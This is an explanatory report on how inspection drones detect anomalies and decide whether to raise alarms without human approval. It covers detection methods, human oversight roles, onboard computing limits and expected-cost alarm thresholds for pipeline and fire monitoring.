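# Early warnings raised by aerial and underwater drones without human approval

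## What does it mean for a drone to decide whether to raise an alarm?

Drones are uncrewed aircraft or underwater vehicles. Companies and public agencies use them to inspect pipelines, listen for whales and look for fires, and they collect more recordings than anyone has time to review. Software therefore sorts the recordings, increasingly while the drone is still out, and sends people a message when something looks wrong. The software "decides" only in the narrow sense that it computes something about an image or a measurement, compares the result with a limit engineers set or a pattern it learned from earlier data, and then sends the message or doesn't.

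A drone following a gas pipeline along the Norwegian seabed might film a dark patch on the pipe. The patch may be a crack, marine growth or a shadow from the drone's own lamp, and nobody is watching the picture live. Either the software reports the patch to a control room or the drone moves on. In *Reliable Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen list cracks, corrosion, chemical leaks, misplaced objects and biological growth among the things that can go unobserved offshore, and they give the drone the job of recognising warning signals and reporting them in real time. Their work at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had support from the energy company Equinor and is the closest literature on the question.

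Their papers call such a machine a "UAS", for unmanned autonomous system. Spahić's thesis defence, *Risk-Informed Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Inspection on Subsea Pipelines*, uses the same abbreviation for an underwater autonomous system. In aviation, UAS usually means unmanned aircraft system, so readers can't tell from the abbreviation alone whether a source concerns the air or the sea.

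### Anomaly, hazard, alarm

The dark patch is an anomaly, a measurement or image that departs from the normal pattern, whether or not it matters. Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen (2023), in *A Novel Warning Identification Framework for Risk-Informed Anomaly Detection*, note that the term covers both desired and undesired phenomena. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the patch is a hazard if it is a crack but not if it is a shadow.

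Anomalies in data and hazards in the world can each occur without the other. Marine growth can cover the early signs of damage, as Spahić notes, so a picture of a pipe with failing steel can look like a picture of any other overgrown pipe. She puts such growth in its own category, "frequent anomalies", although anomalies are normally expected to be rare.

An alarm is a signal to people. exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's guide to the two main industrial standards on alarms, explains that an alarm is an audible or visible indication to the operator of a malfunction or other abnormal condition that requires a timely response. If the operator doesn't need to respond promptly, exida advises, the condition shouldn't be an alarm. The international standard has a separate term, "alert", which the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* reproduces, for a condition that "can require evaluation when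 time allows".

Looking at a photograph seems to count as a response to an alarm. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), a guide for offshore installations, says that every alarm should require an operator response, but it also recognises a "cognitive response", in which the operator only processes information and takes no physical action. Similarly, *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, says that alarms should point to conditions that need "timely assessment or action".

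By this test, many of a drone's findings do not call for an alarm. Slow surface corrosion that a maintenance team will examine next season calls for an alert or a log entry. The dark patch is harder to classify because its urgency depends on what it turns out to be.

### What moves from the operator to the drone

IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard for alarm management, divides what a human operator does about an alarm into three steps: detect, diagnose and respond. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes these steps in more detail. Suppose the level in a tank crosses a limit and a horn sounds. The operator notices the alarm (detect), uses knowledge and skill to interpret it, find the cause and choose a correction (diagnose), and then closes a valve (respond). All three steps must fit within what the standard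 calls the allowable response time, the longest delay between the alarm and the corrective action that still avoids the consequence.

In their 2023 paper, Spahic and colleagues start from the same sequence, in which the operator must detect, diagnose and respond promptly to avoid a hazardous event. They expect the drone to take over detection and diagnosis as systems grow more complex, and even the response in some scenarios. The drone would determine by itself whether something it has observed is an early sign of trouble and whether to sound a warning. This short passage, in a paper about using risk analysis to separate true warnings from false ones, describes an expectation and does not report a trial of such a system.

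The drone does work that the plant operator did in the tank example, and the alarm comes later in the process. In the tank example, the horn sounds before anyone diagnoses the problem. The drone detects and diagnoses the problem before raising the alarm, so the message that reaches the control room ("possible crack", with a position) already contains a conclusion. The person who reads it starts roughly where the plant operator would be after making a diagnosis.

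That makes the conclusion harder to check. AIChE advises operators to compare an alarm with other readings, such as the levels in upstream and downstream vessels after a low-flow alarm. An operator on shore has few other readings to consult about a patch on the seabed. Pipeline pressure is one, but a crack that hasn't leaked yet may not change it. Plant engineers also justify each alarm in advance by recording its cause, its consequence, the corrective action and the time available. Nobody wrote such an entry for this dark patch. People chose the training images and the threshold, and those choices determine whether the patch falls above or below the threshold, in a way that they may not have foreseen.

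There is still a decent argument for handing detection and diagnosis to software. AIChE, drawing partly on a study of eleven vessel overflows, attributes most human failures to those two steps. Much less often, operators knew what to do but turned the wrong valve. Safety analysts typically assume that an operator responds correctly to nine alarms in ten, but only where the action is simple and well documented and the indications are clear. A murky picture of a dark patch is not a clear indication, so nine in ten is probably too generous for a person reviewing pipeline footage. Whether software does better has to be tested, and the handover itself is no evidence that it does.

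### Silence is also a decision

When a drone moves on without raising an alarm, its software has still made a warning decision, and nearly all of its warning decisions during a mission will be of this kind. Spahić worked with 204,000 pipeline images that an autonomous underwater drone had recorded. Software that classified each image separately would decide 204,000 times whether to raise an alarm, and useful software would almost always decide not to.

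False alarms are easier to discover than missed ones, because somebody looks at the patch and sees a shadow, whereas nothing prompts anyone to look when the drone wrongly stays silent. Reducing one error can also increase the other. According to AIChE, designers who prioritize reducing false alarms make it more likely that a valid alarm will be missed. Spahic and colleagues make the same point about inspection, where discarding suspected false alarms can also discard early signs of a hazard.

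When a drone wrongly stays silent, the harm depends on what it does with the image. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate gives an alarm system two functions, to warn and to keep a log, and it separates two ways of keeping a signal off the operator's main screen. Filtering removes the signal from everywhere the operator could find it, while suppression leaves it available at a more detailed level. A drone that deletes the image of the patch has done something like filtering. If it stores the image with a position and a time, a later mission can photograph the same spot, compare the two images, and catch what the software missed. Spahić calls findings that only such a comparison reveals "expanding anomalies"; one example is material degradation that spreads over time.

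### Who approves, who supervises, who acts

A person can be involved in a drone's alarm in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the alarm before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the drone sends the alarm itself while a person supervises and can intervene, for instance by withdrawing it. With the human out of the loop, the drone sends alarms or stays silent and nobody supervises at the time. Industry scales of autonomy often distinguish human roles less finely. The automation company ABB uses levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the human essentially remains in active control, and from level 3 upwards the human has a passive role at most.

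The phrase "human in the loop" can leave unclear which decision the human makes. An alarm doesn't change anything on the pipe, so somebody still has to choose whether to lower the pressure, shut the line, or send a remotely operated vehicle for a closer look. Because a needless shutdown costs far more than a needless message, an operator might let the drone warn without approval but require a person to order any shutdown. Conversely, exida notes that engineers can configure a limit to trigger a control action, or only to log data, without making it an alarm.

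The NTNU work shows why the distinction is needed. A diagram in Spahić's defence puts a human in the loop for decisions made after anomalies are classified, while the 2023 paper has the drone determine on its own whether to sound a warning. Both can describe the same system if the person decides what to do about a warning, but not if the person must approve each warning before it is given.

A person who approves alarms sees only the findings that the software proposes to report, not the areas it passed over. Approval can therefore stop false alarms, but it does nothing about missed ones unless somebody also checks a sample of the areas where the software raised no alarm. In *Risk-informed Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Subsea Pipelines*, a later talk from her post at Equinor, Spahic lists human oversight "(in control, in the loop)" among the principles of responsible AI. The phrase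 leaves open whether the overseer sees any of those areas, and the same question arises wherever the law imposes a duty of oversight.

### Why not have a person watch the footage?

People have long decided when to raise an alarm, and in many cases they still do. For example, a remotely operated vehicle is attached to a cable, and its pilot sees what the camera sees. There are three reasons, not equally strong, to let software decide instead. Drones produce a large volume of data, connections are poor under water, and some hazards develop quickly.

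The number of images makes human review difficult but not impossible. Companies have laid about 8,800 kilometres of pipeline on the Norwegian continental shelf since the 1970s, by Spahić's figure. At two seconds an image, one person would need about 113 hours to look through her 204,000 pictures. An inspection company can pay for that, but it can't get the work done while the drone is still beside the patch. Software that flagged everything odd for the control room to assess wouldn't help much. If it flagged one image in a hundred, it would produce 2,040 alarms. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate considers fewer than one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. At one every ten minutes, those 2,040 alarms would occupy an operator around the clock for two weeks. The software therefore has to hold back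 most of what it finds, and choosing what to hold back takes judgement.

At sea, the poor connection is probably the strongest reason to let a drone raise an alarm without approval. Seawater absorbs radio waves over short distances, so a drone without a cable communicates mostly by sound, which carries far too little data for live video over any useful range. The drone may be able to send a short message about the patch but not the picture it is based on. A person would then have to approve the alarm from a line of text or wait until the drone docks or surfaces. During that wait, the control room receives no alarm, just as if the software had decided not to raise one. The industry's plans make this worse, because in *Autonomous Systems*, a report by a Norwegian industry working group, Fjellheim, Landre and colleagues expect future exploration in deep water and the Arctic.

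The need for speed is a stronger reason to skip human approval for some hazards than for others. A leak or a fire can do great damage before anyone reviews the footage. Corrosion usually takes months or years, so a week's delay in review matters very little. Spahic and colleagues distinguish hazards that develop gradually into a hazardous event from hazards that need a triggering event. The second kind falls between leaks and corrosion in urgency. A dented pipe, for example, might stay harmless for years and then fail after a pressure surge. The alarm could wait for most of that time, but nobody can know in advance when the pipe will fail.

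### Three dimensions of autonomy

"Autonomous" is a loose word for all this. *Energy Industry Perspective on the Definition of Autonomy for Mobile Robots* (Scibilia, Tungland, Røyrøy and colleagues, 2019) reserves it for a system that decides and acts towards intended objectives, and whose actions can be justified by sound reasoning about those objectives. According to the summary by Spahić and colleagues, the paper divides autonomy into six levels, from no automation to a system that needs no human interaction, and treats full autonomy as having several dimensions, of which Spahić and colleagues name three.

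Machine automation covers what the vehicle can do: functions for a specific mission, combinations of functions, and functions that several systems coordinate. Data deliberation covers what it can work out from data, from processing sensor readings on site to reasoning over all the data in the context of the mission, including comparisons with historical data to make predictions. Risk management starts with issuing warnings based on procedures and the situation. At higher levels, the system suggests feasible actions, and at the highest it manages the risk autonomously, continually reassessing the danger and adjusting how critical each warning is.

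Deciding whether to raise an alarm is part of risk management and depends heavily on weighing data. It has little to do with how automated the machine is. A drone can leave its dock, follow a pipe for kilometres and return without help, yet only record a dark patch for someone to find later. A cabled camera steered entirely by a pilot could feed software that sends alarms without asking anyone. An operator can't tell which of these two systems is on offer from a single level of autonomy, whether it comes from a six-step scale or a sales brochure.

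## How does a drone detect something unusual and work out what it is?

Software detects a dark patch on a pipe by computing that it differs from normal pipe, and diagnoses the patch by computing a likely cause. Engineers often write a fast program to check every image for anything unusual and a slower one to diagnose only the images the first program flagged. How well either program works depends heavily on the examples it learned from, and pictures of real damage are scarce.

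### Learning with and without labels

A label describes what an example shows, such as "crack" or "marine growth", and a person usually has to write it. Spahic and colleagues sort detection methods by the labels each method requires.

Supervised detection needs a label on every example, normal or not. For instance, inspectors would mark the cracks in thousands of pipeline pictures, and a program would then adjust a model until its output matched their marks. Spahic and colleagues consider this set-up practically irrelevant to anomaly detection, because it assumes that somebody already knows the anomalies. Their objection holds for rare or new kinds of damage, but it is a bit harsh for pipelines, since inspectors know what corrosion looks like. Szalai and Horváth (2026), who propose a new detection method in *RIFT*, add that supervised models tend to fit the known anomalies too closely. The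 models don't learn the boundary between normal and abnormal, so they miss kinds of anomaly that nobody labelled.

In this literature, semi-supervised detection means training a model only on normal examples and flagging whatever departs from them. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples.) A single label, "normal", covers the whole training set. Either somebody checks that the set contains no anomalies, or the engineers assume that whatever occurs most often is normal. That assumption is risky under water. If marine growth covers most of the pipe in the training pictures, the model will treat overgrown pipe as normal, along with any damage underneath.

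Unsupervised detection needs no labels. The program compares the examples with one another, usually by distance or density, and flags those that differ from the rest. It can find things nobody anticipated, but what it flags depends on the rest of the data, so on a badly corroded pipeline it would flag a clean stretch.

These methods also work in sequence. *Anomaly Detection with Unknown Anomalies* (2021), a study of ship thrusters from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and its partners, starts with an unsupervised search of unlabelled machine data. Experts interpret the results, and the team then builds and tunes a semi-supervised detector. The finished detector caught a real internal leak in a thruster that the existing rule-based alarm system had missed. One leak isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but many papers in this field don't report catching any real fault on real machinery.

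### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

A point anomaly is a single measurement that deviates from all the rest. For example, a drone measuring methane above a pipeline might record about 2 parts per million all morning, except for one reading of 40.

A contextual anomaly is a measurement that looks normal on its own but is unusual in its circumstances. A pipe surface at 30 °C is normal while warm gas flows through the line, but very odd if the operator shut the line a week ago. Context can also show that an apparent anomaly is normal. Spahic and colleagues cite an electrical box that seemed to draw far too much power, although its consumption was normal for its location, the weather and the time of year. The software can only account for context if it is given that information, so a detector that receives only temperatures cannot tell a running pipeline from a closed one.

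A collective anomaly is a group of measurements that is unusual together, even if each measurement is normal on its own. For example, a single low pulse recorded by an underwater drone listening for whales could be almost anything, but a long series of them at regular intervals may well be a fin whale. A detector that examines each pulse separately will miss the whale unless engineers first turn each stretch of recording into a single data point, for instance by counting the pulses and measuring how regular they are.

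### Isolation forest

Spahic and colleagues chose isolation forest as the unsupervised method for their own experiments. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced it in 2008, reasoning that random cuts through the data would separate unusual points from the others sooner because unusual points are few and different.

Suppose the drone describes each stretch of pipe by a few numbers, called features, such as brightness, surface temperature and width on the sonar. The program draws a random sample of stretches, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's smallest and largest values. It splits each part the same way until every stretch is alone or the splitting reaches a preset depth, which produces one tree. The path length of a stretch, h(x), is the number of splits needed to reach the part where it ends up. The program grows many trees from fresh samples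 and averages the stretch's path lengths to get E[h(x)]. In Weka's *IsolationForest*, an implementation in a free machine-learning package, the defaults are 100 trees and 256 points per tree. *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) attributes the figure of 256 to the method's inventors.

The method is easiest to follow with a single feature, such as five methane readings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 parts per million. The first cut falls between 1 and 10 and has a six in nine chance of falling between 4 and 10, which isolates the highest reading immediately. Szalai and Horváth give an exact formula for the average path in the one-feature case, for infinitely many fully grown trees. For each gap between neighbouring readings, the formula divides the gap's width by the distance from the reading in question to the gap's far end, then adds the results. For the reading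 of 10 that gives 6/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9, or about 1.4 cuts. For the reading of 3 it gives 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/1 + 6/7, or about 3.4.

Path lengths grow with the size of the sample, so the program divides by a typical path length for that size, c(n). The formula comes from computer science, where it gives the average number of steps in an unsuccessful search of a binary search tree with n entries:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

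Here H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is close to ln(m) + 0.577. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, and c(256) is therefore about 12.24 − 1.99, or 10.2. The anomaly score is then

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

A stretch of pipe with an average path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.2), or about 0.76. An average path of 10.2 gives 2^(−1), or exactly 0.5, so a stretch that scores 0.5 is about as hard to isolate as a typical point. An average path of 15 gives 0.36. The scale nominally runs from 0 for normal to 1 for anomalous, but isolating anything takes at least one cut, so with samples of 256 the score can't exceed about 0.93.

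The method has known weaknesses. Because each cut uses one feature at a time, the scores contain artefacts that follow the axes of the data, and an odd combination of individually ordinary values can be hard to isolate. A tight cluster of anomalies can also be mistaken for a normal region (masking), though drawing small samples reduces this. The cuts are random, so two forests grown from the same data will give the same patch somewhat different scores. Szalai and Horváth replace the random cuts with a calculation based on the distances between points. They report accuracy comparable to isolation forest on standard benchmarks, and much less variation between runs for the version they designed for large datasets.

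A more basic limit is that the score measures how isolated a point is, which may not match how dangerous it is. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proved that the method is effective at finding points that are geometrically isolated within a sample, a guarantee that few methods in this field have. But a plastic bag caught on the pipe may be far more isolated, by brightness and width, than a hairline crack. When Spahic and colleagues tried the method on tremor data from a mine, many of the points it isolated were not hazards.

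### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

Isolation forest works on a modest number of features. A photograph has millions of pixel values, and a random cut on the brightness of one pixel gives almost no information about the pipe. Engineers can instead use an autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses the image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. During training on pictures of sound pipe, the program adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt pictures resemble the originals. The list is too short to carry every detail, so the network learns to preserve what pictures of sound pipe have in common.

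Reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. For example, four neighbouring pixels might have brightness 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, where the third lies on a thin dark line. A network that has only processed clean pipe might rebuild all four as 0.8. The differences are then 0, 0, 0.6 and 0, so the error is 0.6²/4, or 0.09. The error for an unmarked strip would be close to zero. The idea is older than neural networks. Principal component analysis, which Szalai and Horváth list among the early baselines, fits a flat surface through the data and flags points far from it. An autoencoder does something similar with a curved surface.

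A large error means that the network couldn't rebuild the image accurately, which can happen for harmless reasons. A passing fish or the sharp edge of a shadow may produce a larger error than a crack. An autoencoder can also miss a crack, which is harder to notice. Some autoencoders rebuild things that weren't in their training data quite well, and if they rebuild a crack accurately, it produces no error. Engineers can combine an autoencoder with an isolation forest, as *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026) does for operating data from a particle accelerator, but both parts still measure only how unusual the data is.

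### Classifying, boxing and outlining

If inspectors have labelled enough pictures, a convolutional network can directly identify what an image shows. The network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds strongly where the pixels match its pattern, such as an edge or a thin dark line, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. Training on the labelled pictures sets the numbers in the filters.

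The output depends on the task. An image classifier gives the whole picture a score for each class, say 0.7 for crack, 0.2 for growth and 0.1 for shadow. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, which lets the software outline a patch of corrosion and, if the distance to the pipe is known, estimate its area.

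An object detector can be enough for a warning system. Farahani, Hossein Motlagh and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Semantics*, describe another group's power-line drone that transmits only cases where vegetation has come closer than a set limit, along with the position. They also note that such systems handle only defect categories defined beforehand. If a classifier's only classes are crack, growth and shadow, it has to divide its scores for an anchor scar among them, and it can still give one of them a high score.

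Published accuracy figures also need careful reading. *Edge-Optimized Vision-Language Models for Underground Infrastructure Assessment* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.834 for a very small segmentation network for sewers and culverts. F1 combines precision, the share of reported defects that are real, with recall, the share of real defects that the network finds. A network with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.74 has an F1 of about 0.83, and so does one with a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.95. The first network misses about a quarter of the defects, while about a quarter of the second network's findings are wrong, and this difference matters a great deal to whoever receives the alarms.

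### Why a score is not yet a probability of harm

An isolation score of 0.76 doesn't mean a 76% chance that something is unusual. Reconstruction error isn't a probability either, and it has no fixed scale, since a grainier camera would raise it for every image. The classifier's scores add up to one, but they can be read as probabilities only if the network is calibrated, meaning that about seven in ten of the patches it scores at 0.7 for a crack really are cracks. Engineers have to test calibration on labelled pictures, since a network's confidence is a poor guide to it. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) compares models that process pictures and text together, and finds that BLIP is a little less confident than LLaVA and is the best calibrated of the models tested.

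If the 0.7 proves accurate in testing, it is the probability that the patch is a crack, provided the picture is like those in the test. The figure no longer applies if cracks are much rarer on the actual pipeline or the water is murkier. The probability that a crack will injure someone or cause a spill is a separate figure. It depends on the crack's depth, the pressure in the pipe and how soon the crack is repaired, none of which the picture shows.

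### Naming the cause, finding the place, comparing sensors

An unusual reading may come from a problem with the drone itself. Strong wind blurs pictures and a failing sensor produces strange readings, so software should rule these out before it reports a fault in the pipe. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) describes a monitor for this purpose. It combines 44 rules, which a program extracted from the main phases of drone missions, with a majority vote among five unsupervised models. In a flight simulator, it found 93.84% of anomalies across six types of fault, and more than 99% of those caused by heavy wind and sensor faults, with an overall false positive rate of 2.33%. Real flights are messier than simulated ones, and even a 2.33% rate could produce frequent false alarms if the monitor runs several times a second.

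The control room also needs to know where the patch is. A box, an outline or a map of reconstruction error shows its position in the image. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a large network computes so that similar things get similar lists. The method compares the embedding of each part of a scene with those from normal scenes and identifies the part with no close match as the anomaly. On simulated driving scenes, the best version performed about as well as GPT-4o, a large commercial model from OpenAI, and also located the anomaly precisely.

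Locating what an image shows is harder underwater than from the air, because aircraft can use satellite positioning but the signals don't reach a submerged drone. The drone has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows until the drone corrects it. On a pipeline, it can do this using a numbered joint or a weld of known position.

A drone can use several sensors to distinguish causes that it would confuse with only one. A camera records colour and texture but fails in murky water. Sonar measures distance from echoes, so it can still show shape there, though usually in less detail. If the sonar detects a bump where the camera recorded the dark patch, the patch is more likely to be growth. If it detects a flat surface, the patch may be a shadow, a stain or a crack too narrow for the sonar to detect. A second picture from a different angle helps distinguish a crack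 from a shadow cast by the drone's own lamp, because the shadow will move. Even with these checks, the software may still be unable to tell a stain from a crack.

Fire detection has a similar problem. Baydemir (2026), in the review *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures for wildfire detection and suppression*, finds that thermal cameras generally work better through smoke than ordinary cameras do, but hot surfaces can look like fire in their images. Thermal cameras also fail at thermal crossover, when an object and its background reach the same temperature. An ordinary camera could show that a hot surface is a sunlit metal roof, but the two sensors deliver data at different rates, and the software needs a rule for which to use when their readings conflict. If smoke degrades both cameras at once, two weak signals that match are little better as evidence than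 one.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and generates a written answer. It is appealing for diagnosis because it can describe things that nobody defined a class for in advance. But it is slow and can make things up, so researchers have mostly run a faster detector first.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for drones. Software turns the camera image into a short text, and a small language model turns the text into an embedding. The program compares this embedding with stored ones from uneventful flights and flags an anomaly if even the closest ones are too different. If the program flags an anomaly, a large language model judges whether it is dangerous while the drone keeps its escape routes open. The drone carries on if the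 model judges the anomaly harmless and otherwise lands somewhere else.

The second stage matters because the first flags many normal observations. Sinha's group set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal observations, so about one normal observation in twenty will exceed it. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which applies a similar detector with the same 0.95 setting to images from a surface vessel's camera, reports a false positive rate of about 0.04. At that rate, the 204,000 pipeline images from Spahić's thesis would produce about 8,000 false flags. The vessel's detector caught every hazard in a small test, but the hazards had been edited into the pictures.

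To test the large model, Sinha and colleagues gave it written scenarios for an air taxi, with both dangerous and harmless anomalies. GPT-4, told to reason step by step, intervened in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the reasoning, it intervened in 65% and 6%. Llama 2, a much smaller model, intervened in 52% and 46%, barely better than chance. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

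In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the landing place the language model had chosen, compared with 15% of the time for a planner that began looking for an escape only after the danger appeared. This result depends on the model answering within 1.5 seconds. When the researchers timed the real components, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, the most accurate method in the study, took an average of 18.9 seconds over a network connection, too long to meet that limit.

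In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the delay by doing the slow reasoning in advance. A large model lists what could go wrong in a given environment, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". During the mission, a fast program only checks whether a new description is unusually close to an item on the list. They compare the list to failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering exercise.

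The planning part ran on a real quadrotor, but the error rates come from synthetic scenes and from a walking robot in a room under construction. On the robot's data, the best embedding model recognised 82% of the unsafe descriptions and passed 98% of the safe ones. Another recognised only 51% of the unsafe descriptions, so the choice of embedding model can decide whether the system works. A reasoning model, o4-mini, asked about each description on the spot, caught every unsafe one but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones.

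Both of these systems protect the drone itself. Farahani and colleagues worked on a task closer to inspection. They ran an object detector and a small vision-language model, SmolVLM-256, on pictures of bridges, using a Jetson, a compact computer of the kind that drones carry. The detector had been trained to find bearings, gusset plates and other bridge parts, but it gave little information about their condition, so the language model was used to describe it. Before the researchers adapted the language model to bridges, it produced descriptions such as "The concrete is gray and the metal is black". Afterwards, its descriptions included flaking, staining and oxidation at the edges.

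The new descriptions are more useful to read, but the paper doesn't establish whether they are correct, because it gives only a handful of samples and no count of errors. The training captions also came from GPT-4o, so the small model may have learned the larger one's mistakes. One description from the adapted model reports "no visible cracks or pitting" on a bearing. If a statement like that is wrong, it amounts to a missed alarm, and it would reassure an operator more than no report would. In the sewer study that used the small segmentation network, by contrast, experts verified the training descriptions.

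### What fits on board

The detector in the bridge study needed about 0.14 seconds per image and the vision-language model about 2.8 seconds. A ten-second video at 30 frames a second (300 images) would therefore take the detector 42 seconds and the language model 14 minutes. Those 14 minutes of computing would use only about 0.6% of a typical inspection drone's battery, but hovering until the computer finishes would use much more.

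Larger models are slower still. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports an average of 2.3 seconds for a compressed model with 1.8 billion parameters on a modest graphics processor, and 31 seconds for a model with 11 billion. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model to about half a second by compressing it, but their work was for cars, which can carry heavier computers than most drones.

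| Model | Where it ran | Time per image or query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (text embedding) | Jetson | 0.03 s | Sinha and colleagues |
| YOLO26M (object detector) | Jetson | 0.14 s | Farahani and colleagues |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B, compressed | computer for a car | 0.5 s | Runwal and colleagues |
| Moondream, 1.8 billion parameters | RTX 4050 graphics processor | 2.3 s | *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* |
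| SmolVLM-256, 0.26 billion parameters | Jetson | 2.8 s | Farahani and colleagues |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | remote server | 18.9 s | Sinha and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion parameters | RTX 4050 graphics processor | 31 s | *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* |

A delay of 31 seconds can crash a drone that is waiting for instructions on where to land, but it makes no difference to a warning about corrosion. An inspection computer does need to keep up with the camera. If the drone takes one picture a second and a fast detector passes on one in twenty, the slower language model has 20 seconds for each. SmolVLM-256 is easily fast enough, but the 11-billion-parameter model is not. The language model never receives what the detector missed, so if the detector finds 90% of the cracks and the language model recognises 90% of those,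 the pair finds 81%.

The drone could also send its pictures to a remote server for analysis. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) timed the same small model on an onboard Jetson computer, on a remote server, and divided between the two. They did not measure accuracy. With a good mobile connection, the server took 0.8 seconds and the onboard computer took 2.7. With a poor connection, the server took 3.9 seconds, so the onboard computer was faster. Dividing the work was never the fastest option, but it reduced the energy drawn from the drone's battery by about 42%.

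The average picture in that study took up 821 kilobytes, and a written answer took up about 10 kilobytes. If an underwater acoustic link carries 10 kilobits a second, which is a fair assumption, the picture would take 11 minutes to send and the answer 8 seconds. A submerged drone therefore has to make its diagnosis on board to report it promptly.

The model therefore has to be small or heavily compressed, and compression can make it less accurate without making it slower. Runwal and colleagues obtained their half-second result with one compression format. With another, NF4, recall fell to 10.6%, so the model missed roughly nine in ten anomalies. Engineers who compress a model to fit a drone have to measure again how many anomalies it misses.

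## How strong must the evidence be before an alarm is raised?

If a drone's software estimates a 5% probability that a dark patch is a crack, whether that is enough for an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed crack would do. It is more than enough if a false alarm takes ten minutes of a technician's time and a missed crack means an oil spill, but it may be far too little if every alarm shuts down the pipeline.

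### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed one. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

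If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it falls to 10%. This rule is a special case of a principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Whatever loss is assigned to each combination of decision and outcome, the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

The derivation assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, although a correct alarm still leads to a repair bill. The simplest fix is to define C_M as the extra cost of finding the damage late. If a warning would come too late to change anything, C_M is zero and no probability justifies the alarm. Costs also vary by location. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes using a separate threshold for each case, so a crack beside a crewed platform could trigger an alarm at a lower probability than the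 same crack far out at sea.

The rule needs a real probability, but a network's raw score usually isn't one. Engineers who have only raw scores can try many thresholds on labelled pictures and keep the one with the lowest total cost. They then have to correct for the base rate, because a test set in which half the pictures show cracks makes misses look far more common than they would be on a real pipeline.

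### Moving the threshold

Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. The more the scores of dangerous and harmless cases overlap, the more false alarms the system raises for each additional danger it detects.

In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) measured the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms on 4,306 test photographs from D-Fire, a public collection. With the alarm threshold at a score of 0.5, a small detector, YOLOv8n, missed 17.3% of the pictures with fire or smoke and gave false alarms on 0.7% of the pictures without either. At 0.25, it missed 4.3%, but false alarms rose to 2.4%.

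If one picture in 1,000 showed a fire, the lower threshold would catch 130 more fires in a million pictures and add about 17,000 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed fire does more than about 130 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The same threshold can also produce different miss rates in different detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, a second detector in the study, YOLOv5s, had a miss rate of 8.4%, about half that of YOLOv8n. An operator who swapped one for the other and kept the same threshold would change the miss rate without knowing it.

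### When most alarms are false

In an example with invented numbers, a drone inspects 10,000 pipeline segments, 10 of which are damaged (a base rate of 0.1%). The software flags 95% of damaged segments (its sensitivity) and 2% of sound ones (its false-positive rate). On average it flags 9.5 damaged segments and 199.8 sound ones, so about 4.5% of the flagged segments are damaged (its precision).

Most of this is because damage is rare. If 1,000 of the segments were damaged, the same software would flag 950 of them and 180 sound ones, so 84% of its flags would be correct.

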